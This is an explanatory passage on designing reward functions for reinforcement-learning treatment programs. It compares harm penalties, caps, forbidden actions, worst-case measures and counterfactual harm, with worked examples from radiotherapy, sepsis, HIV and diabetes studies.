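Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only three included a prospective trial in people. Two used a simulator, and 45 relied entirely on old records. In one of the few human trials, which Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, a program recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. This was a small before-and-after comparison, and the program was designed to control blood sugar, not to reduce recorded emergencies.

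No published patient trial appears to have tested a policy trained with a penalty for emergency visits or hospital admissions. Basu and colleagues plan a stepped-wedge trial of PEARL, a newer system that chooses actions by their predicted effect on acute events.

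## Should harm be a penalty, a limit or a comparison?

Designers can put harm into the objective by penalizing recorded events. They can also weigh harm against a benefit, cap total harm or forbid certain actions. Another option is to count an outcome as harm only if a different action would have gone better for the same patient.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose the health plan surveys members about pain, mood and housing, and turns the answers into a benefit score. The program then maximises

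expected benefit − c × expected events,

where c is the penalty for one event. An action that adds 0.1 to the benefit score and raises the risk of an event by 2 percentage points changes this total by 0.1 − 0.02c. The program chooses the action as long as c is below 5 and rejects it once c is above 5. So the penalty is a price, and a designer who sets it at 5 is saying that avoiding one event is worth giving up 5 units of benefit. A penalty-only reward amounts to an infinite price, because no benefit can make up for an event.

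Applying the same penalty for harm across a program keeps decisions consistent. Without it, one team of coordinators might accept the action above while another rejects an action that adds a benefit of 0.3 for the same 2 points of risk. If the first team stopped taking its action and the second started taking the one it had rejected, members would gain more benefit with no more adverse events.

But somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and there may be no good way to justify the number. It also depends on the units. If the plan rescored its survey from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the penalty would have to be ten times as large to produce the same decisions. A penalty also doesn't limit the total harm. If thousands of actions each have a benefit that slightly outweighs their risk, the program will recommend them all.

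#### Tumour control and complications

In radiotherapy, doctors already estimate both sides of the trade. A higher dose raises the probability of controlling the tumour (TCP) and also the probability of a complication in healthy tissue (NTCP). Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*, trained a program to adjust the daily dose partway through treatment for lung or liver cancer. Its basic reward is

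r = TCP × (1 − NTCP).

If the two outcomes were independent, this would be the probability of controlling the tumour without a complication.

The designer doesn't choose a weight for complications, but the formula still implies one, and it varies from patient to patient. An extra percentage point of complication risk raises the product if it brings more than TCP / (1 − NTCP) points of tumour control. When the risk of a complication is 20%, that threshold is one point for a patient with an 80% chance of control and a quarter of a point for a patient with a 20% chance. The formula therefore gives complications less weight when the treatment is unlikely to work, which may be the opposite of what such a patient wants.

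The product also gives some very different outcomes the same value. It is zero for any patient with a complication, whether or not the tumour is controlled.

Niraula and colleagues multiply the tumour control probability (TCP) by the probability of avoiding normal tissue complications (1 − NTCP), then add bonuses for meeting clinical goals. For lung cancer, the bonus is 2 points if TCP is above 70% and NTCP is below 17.2%, or 1 point if TCP is above 50% and NTCP is below 50%. These bonuses outweigh the product, which can't exceed 1. A dose that gives 71% control and 17% complications scores 2.59, while a higher dose that gives 90% control and 18% complications scores 1.74. The reward therefore favours giving up 19 percentage points of tumour control to avoid one percentage point of complications, so in practice the bonus works more like a limit than a penalty.

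The risks in the formula are also uncertain, because only one of the liver patients had an uncontrolled tumour and seven had toxicity. Nobody could observe what another dose would have done, so Niraula and colleagues judged each recommendation by whether it was higher or lower than the clinician's dose. For example, if a patient had an uncontrolled tumour and no complication, a higher dose counted as good. If the patient had both, a lower dose counted as good, although it would have made tumour control less likely. By this test, the program improved on 74% of the decisions that had ended badly in lung cancer, but only 30% in liver cancer.

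### A limit fixes the amount

Instead of pricing events, a designer can cap them. The problem is then to find the policy π that

maximises B(π), subject to E(π) ≤ d,

where B is the expected benefit, E is the expected number of events and d is the cap. This differs from HACO's risk gate, which removed risky records before training and put no cap on the events that the new policy would cause.

The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the cap back into a price. The *Lagrangian* is

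B(π) − λ × (E(π) − d),

and the algorithm adjusts λ as it learns. When the policy's expected events exceed the cap, λ rises, and when they fall below it, λ falls, though never below zero. For a fixed λ, the program is solving the penalty problem with c equal to λ. The designer chooses the cap, and the algorithm finds the price that meets it.

A penalty and a limit can give the same policy today but different policies after conditions change. In an example with 1,000 members, an action adds 0.1 to the benefit score of each member who receives it. The table shows how many members receive it with a penalty of 4 per event and with a limit of 10 extra events.

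| Extra risk per member | Price of 4: members | Price of 4: extra events | Cap of 10: members | Cap of 10: extra events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 points | 1,000 | 20 | 500 | 10 |
| 4 points | 0 | 0 | 250 | 10 |

With a fixed penalty, the number of adverse events can double before the program suddenly stops recommending the action. A limit keeps the number of events the same, but fewer members benefit.

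A cap suits a health plan that knows how many extra emergency visits it would tolerate but can't put a value on each visit. However, nothing rewards the program for staying below the cap. In the last row, it uses its full allowance of 10 events to gain 25 units of benefit, or 2.5 per event, which the plan might consider too little. The program must also treat identical members differently, because the cap lets it offer the action to only 250 of them. And if the designer sets the cap lower than any policy can achieve, λ keeps rising until the benefit hardly affects the program's choices.

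A cap on recorded events also isn't a cap on the harm that the records miss.

#### What an average can hide

Suppose a designer scores an emergency visit as 1 unit of harm and a death as 100. One policy gives every patient a 2% chance of an emergency visit, and another gives every patient a 1 in 5,000 chance of death. Both have an expected harm of 0.02 units per patient, so any cap on expected harm would allow both or rule out both. Zhao warns that such limits may not be enough when a rare violation is severe.

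One remedy is to cap each kind of harm separately. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) sets up learning from past records this way, with a separate limit on each safety cost. If deaths had their own cap, avoiding many emergency visits couldn't make up for exceeding it.

Another remedy is to limit the average cost among the worst-off patients. In the example, the worst-off 1% of patients under the first policy all have an emergency visit, so the group's average cost is 1. Under the second policy, 2% of the worst-off group die, so the group's average cost is 2. A cap between 1 and 2 would exclude the policy that causes deaths.

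An average can also hide harm to particular people. A policy that makes an emergency visit certain for one patient in a hundred, and gives everyone else no risk, has the same average risk as a policy that gives every patient a 1% risk. Results from MedGym, the treatment simulator, suggest that this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues measured the share of time each simulated patient spent in a safe range. The table gives averages for policies that apply the same rule to all patients, with the standard deviation between patients in brackets.

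| Algorithm | How it learned | Sepsis: time with lactate below 4 mmol/L | Low blood pressure: time at 65 mmHg or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Trial and error in the simulator | 89% (29) | 53% (35) |
| Guarded Conservative Q-learning | Simulated records | 90% (22) | 65% (31) |
| Deep Q-learning | Simulated records | 79% (39) | not reported |

TRPO-Lagrangian is a standard algorithm that penalizes safety violations with an adjustable weight. For sepsis, it kept patients safe 89% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points, which is close to the largest possible for that average. A spread that wide arises only when most patients are safe nearly all the time and roughly one in ten is hardly ever safe.

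The two offline methods in the table have no cap on harm. Guarded Conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic algorithm, kept patients with low blood pressure in the safe range more of the time than the Lagrangian method. With only 10 test patients, the difference could easily be due to chance. The sepsis results aren't directly comparable, because the Lagrangian method was tested on 70 patients and the offline methods on 10.

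### Forbidden actions

Some actions are dangerous enough that no benefit should justify them. Zhao argues that firm clinical exclusions should not be encoded only as large negative rewards, because the optimisation can still favour an excluded action when other rewards outweigh the penalty.

For example, even after Festor and colleagues added a penalty for hazardous doses to the AI Clinician, it would still recommend a hazardous dose if it estimated a large enough gain in survival. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as with TTL+ITD's estimated value of zero, and an error of that kind could cancel a large penalty.

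A more reliable method is to remove forbidden actions from the list before the program chooses:

recommended action = the action with the highest Q among those allowed in state s.

This works no matter how wrong the value estimates are. Staff can test it by entering example patient data and checking that the forbidden action never appears.

*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach for chronic disease programmes. A separate software layer, which the policy can't override, enforces patient consent and limits how often and at what time of day the policy may contact a patient. High-risk decisions, such as starting a drug at a high dose, go to a clinician regardless of the policy's confidence. In care coordination, a limit on contact frequency would prevent daily calls that lead members to leave the list, even if the reward favoured those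 calls.

The designer has to write a ban in advance, and even good rules, such as the sepsis guidelines, have exceptions. Several bans together can also leave no permitted action, so the software needs a fallback, such as asking a clinician. Bans are better at stopping dangerous actions than at preventing neglect. To stop a program from ignoring a member with chest pain, the designer has to forbid every response except the urgent ones.

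### Learning what to avoid from the worst outcomes

If nobody can specify in advance which treatments to avoid, a program can try to learn this from old records. The dead-ends method does so by estimating the lowest achievable risk of death after each treatment. Killian and colleagues replaced that estimate with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome among the worst fraction α of cases. They kept the same rule, so the proportion of the time a treatment is used can't exceed 1 + CVaR.

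CVaR is simple to calculate when the only penalty is −1 for death. Suppose α is 10% and a treatment carries a 5% risk of death. Half of the worst tenth of cases die, so CVaR is −0.5, and the cap on the treatment falls from 95% of patients to 50%. If the risk is 10% or 60%, everyone in the worst tenth dies, CVaR is −1 and the cap is zero. In theory, then, this version of CVaR multiplies small risks by ten and gives the same value for all risks above 10%. In a group of very sick patients, it could rule out every treatment.

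A designer could therefore get much the same warnings from the original estimates by lowering the alarm threshold. But Killian and colleagues found that their method was also more accurate. They tested it on 1,237 patients with sepsis, 167 of whom died. They measured how well the warnings separated the patients who died from those who survived, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Version | Accuracy |
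|---|---|
| Original dead-ends method | 0.66 |
| With a pessimism penalty | 0.77 |
| With the full range of outcomes | 0.77 |
| With both | 0.79 |

The pessimism penalty, borrowed from Conservative Q-learning, provides most of the improvement without CVaR. The rest probably comes from how the networks learn when they model the whole range of outcomes.

Earlier warnings also bring more false alarms. The new method moved the first alarm earlier by about as much for patients who survived as for patients who died. Clinicians can adjust α and the alarm thresholds to suit their tolerance for false alarms, but reducing them means losing some of the extra hours of warning.

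### Harm as a comparison

The designs so far count a bad outcome whether or not a different action would have prevented it. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a narrower definition. An action harms a patient if the outcome is worse than the same patient would have had under a stated alternative, called the reference action. If Y(a) is the outcome after action a and a′ is the reference, the harm rate among patients in state x is

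HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′), given state x).

The program then learns from a utility at each step:

utility = outcome − β × harm rate.

Under this definition, the member's appendicitis doesn't count against the coordinator's text, because she would have had appendicitis anyway. The definition removes much of the noise in an ordinary event penalty and is closer to what people usually mean by harming someone.

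The definition changes what counts as harm, but the designer still has to choose between a penalty and a limit. Here β is a penalty, but Li and colleagues also show that maximising the outcome under a suitable limit on the harm rate gives the same policy.

#### Four patients and two operations

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with four invented patients who each face two decisions, both between surgery and medication. Their records look the same, so the program can't tell which treatment would be better for each patient.

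Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30. But at each decision, two of the four patients do worse with surgery than they would have with medication, so the average harm rate is 1/2. Giving surgery first and medication second produces a total of 18 + 11 = 29 and lowers the average harm rate to 1/4.

Whether the second policy is better depends on β. At the second decision, surgery raises the average outcome per patient from 2.75 to 3 and the harm rate from 0 to 1/2. The program therefore chooses medication if β is above 0.5.

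The harm rate counts how many people are harmed but not how badly, so a slightly worse outcome counts as much as a disastrous one. Li and colleagues offer a second measure, the harm value, which uses the size of the loss. Both measures compare outcomes at a single step, so an injury that appears later lowers a later outcome but doesn't count as harm from the earlier action.

The choice of reference action affects what can count as harm. The reference action always has a harm rate of zero because it can't be worse than itself. If the designer of an outreach program chose not contacting a patient as the reference, neglect could never count as harm. Sending a text message that missed an infected foot could count if the reference were a home visit.

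#### The correlation that no data can reveal

Nobody can observe how the same patient would have done under both actions, so even a perfect trial shows only how each group did.

Suppose a large trial finds that 10% of patients die with a treatment and 12% die without it. Perhaps the treatment saved 2% of patients and killed nobody. Or perhaps it saved all of the 12% who would have died without it and killed a different 10%. Both cases would produce the same trial results, so the harm rate could be anything from 0 to 10%.

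Li and colleagues fill this gap with an assumption. A *copula* is a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one, and theirs needs a number ρ for the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. With a common version, the harm rate is

HR = Φ((mean under a′ − mean under a) / σ), where σ² = σₐ² + σₐ′² − 2ρσₐσₐ′.

Here Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and σₐ and σₐ′ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes. Suppose treatment improves the average outcome by 1 unit and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if ρ is 0.5, 13% if ρ is 0.9 and zero if ρ is 1. The data would look the same whatever ρ is. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend trying a range of values. They also have to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment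 and the outcome.

#### Results for HIV treatment

Li and colleagues tested the method on five years of monthly records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, though they call this a real-world application. The program chose among four groups of drug combinations, one of which was the reference. The ranges in the table cover ρ values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Estimated outcome (higher is better) | Estimated harm rate |
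|---|---|---|
| Recorded treatment | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Random treatment | 3.36 | 33.9% |
| Maximise outcome only | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| β = 3 | 5.32 to 5.70 | 12.2% to 13.0% |
| β = 5 | 5.09 to 5.25 | 8.1% to 11.3% |
| β = 7 | 4.90 to 5.10 | 6.5% to 7.7% |

They report that the method cuts harm by about 70% with a comparable outcome when β is above 3. For β of 5 and 7, harm falls by 58% to 76% and the outcome is 13% to 19% lower, which a patient may not consider comparable.

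It is also unclear whether the program found the right trade-off for the chosen β. With β at 3 and ρ at 0, the policy that ignores harm scores 6.06 − 3 × 0.268, or 5.26, while the harm-aware policy scores 5.32 − 3 × 0.122, or 4.95. By this measure, the policy that ignores harm does better in five of the nine settings. The comparison is rough, because the estimates are noisy and training discounts later months, but it suggests that the harm-aware policies are often more cautious than β justifies.

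The test of ρ is weaker than it looks because Li and colleagues seem to have varied ρ in training but kept it fixed when they measured harm. The harm rate of the policy that ignores harm should change with ρ, which is part of the formula, but the published figure is 26.8% for all three values. The table therefore shows how the learned policy responds to the assumption about ρ, but not how much the measured harm would change.

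The comparison with recorded treatment doesn't show that the program would beat doctors, either. Li and colleagues represented past treatment by how often each drug group was used, regardless of the patient's condition, which may be why this baseline did no better than random choice.

### Should this kind of harm guide decisions?

Statisticians disagree about whether harm to an individual, defined this way, should influence treatment. The alternative, *interventionist* definition uses only what an experiment can measure. Under this definition, a treatment is harmful for a group of similar patients if they do worse on average with it than without it.

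*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), by Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, argues against relying on the counterfactual definition. Its most serious objection is that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual harm will generally let more people die. In the trial above, if the treatment kills 10% of patients and saves a different 12%, a designer who gives extra weight to those killed may withhold it. With a utility of −1 for each death, any β above 0.2 leads to withholding the treatment, and two more patients in every hundred die. If the treatment instead killed nobody and saved 2%, the same designer would give it, although no trial of the two options could distinguish the two cases. The paper also quotes the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

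The argument for the counterfactual view is that saving one patient doesn't cancel out killing another. If a doctor gives a drug to a patient who would have recovered without it, and the drug kills the patient, a lower average death rate doesn't excuse the doctor. Li and colleagues appeal to "do no harm" in this sense. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, the best-known defenders of this approach, object to the claim that a rational decision maker could use only the interventionist view. They have also argued that combining a trial with records of what patients chose for themselves can sometimes narrow the range of possible harm rates.

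In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply that they never wanted to banish counterfactual reasoning. They analyse Mueller and Pearl's examples and conclude that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. If they are right, the choice of definition matters only in controversial cases, where people also disagree about how to weigh causing a death against preventing one.

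A newer objection applies when there are more than two treatments. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) uses a tuberculosis example to show that comparing treatments in pairs can produce a circle, in which each treatment is less harmful than the next. An invented case with three patients, where higher outcomes are better, shows how this happens.

| Treatment | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Average |
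|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Two of the three patients do better with A than with B, two do better with B than with C, and two do better with C than with A. A designer who always picks whichever of two treatments is less harmful to most patients would keep switching from C to B to A and back to C. Comparing averages can't produce such a cycle, and by that measure the three treatments here are equally good.

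Li and colleagues avoid the circle by comparing every action with a single reference. The reference counts as harmless by definition, so whichever action is chosen as the reference ranks first when average outcomes are equal. The method therefore favours whatever the designer treats as normal care, which is reasonable if that care is good but a problem if it is neglect.

The interventionists have the stronger argument about how to choose between policies, because a program shouldn't base decisions on a number no one can check. The counterfactual definition is still useful as a warning that even when a policy has good average results, some people would have been better off with something else. Researchers can look for recorded characteristics that identify those people, then use a trial to compare average outcomes among people who share them.

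### Rewarding disease control

A designer can also start from what the patient should gain. Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, propose rewarding a program for bringing chronic diseases under control. For diabetes, the main measure is HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The program earns a reward the first time a patient reaches each of three milestones:

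- a meaningful improvement, such as a fall of at least 1 percentage point in HbA1c;
- a larger step, such as reaching the full target dose of a drug;
- sustained control, which for most patients means an HbA1c below 7%.

Each action also has a cost, which covers the burden on patients and staff. The weights follow a new federal payment model that pays care organisations when enough patients reach either an improvement target or a control target.

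This design fixes two problems with a penalty-only reward. It gives credit for better blood sugar, and the program no longer gains when a record ends early. Rewards also come more often than they would for survival alone. Singh and colleagues estimate between 0.7 and 1.5 positive rewards per patient per year, compared with about 0.01 a year for rewards based on deaths.

More frequent rewards didn't produce better policies, though, when Singh and colleagues used simulated patients to compare the three-milestone reward with a single reward at the end of the record. Both versions gave more weight to the records of clinicians whose patients had done well.

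| Policy | Diabetes controlled | Blood pressure controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated clinicians | 27% | 14% |
| Three-milestone reward | 17% | 12% |
| Single reward at the end | 42% | 18% |

The three-milestone policy did worse than the clinicians it learned from. Singh and colleagues suggest that it received too much reward for partial improvement and too little incentive to reach full control. They still favour the milestones because these match the payment model. They expect the milestones to work better with more detailed patient data but haven't shown this. The simulation is also simple, with only six actions and three types of clinician.

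The formula rewards speed only through discounting, because a milestone is worth the same amount whenever the patient reaches it. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, control in week 10 is worth 0.90 of its full weight, and control in week 30 is worth 0.74. After the third milestone, no rewards remain and every further action lowers the total, so the formula would favour doing as little as possible even if the patient's blood sugar began to rise again. Singh and colleagues suggest a penalty for patients who stop making progress or lose control, but the main formula doesn't include it.

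The reward also has no term for adverse events. Some diabetes drugs can push blood sugar dangerously low, and the program receives the same reward whether a patient collapses on the way to an HbA1c of 6.9% or gets there safely. Singh and colleagues allow a looser target for frail patients and those at risk of low blood sugar, which reduces the danger without measuring it. To make the program account for these collapses, a designer would have to add a penalty or a cap for such events, or forbid the drug doses most likely to cause them.
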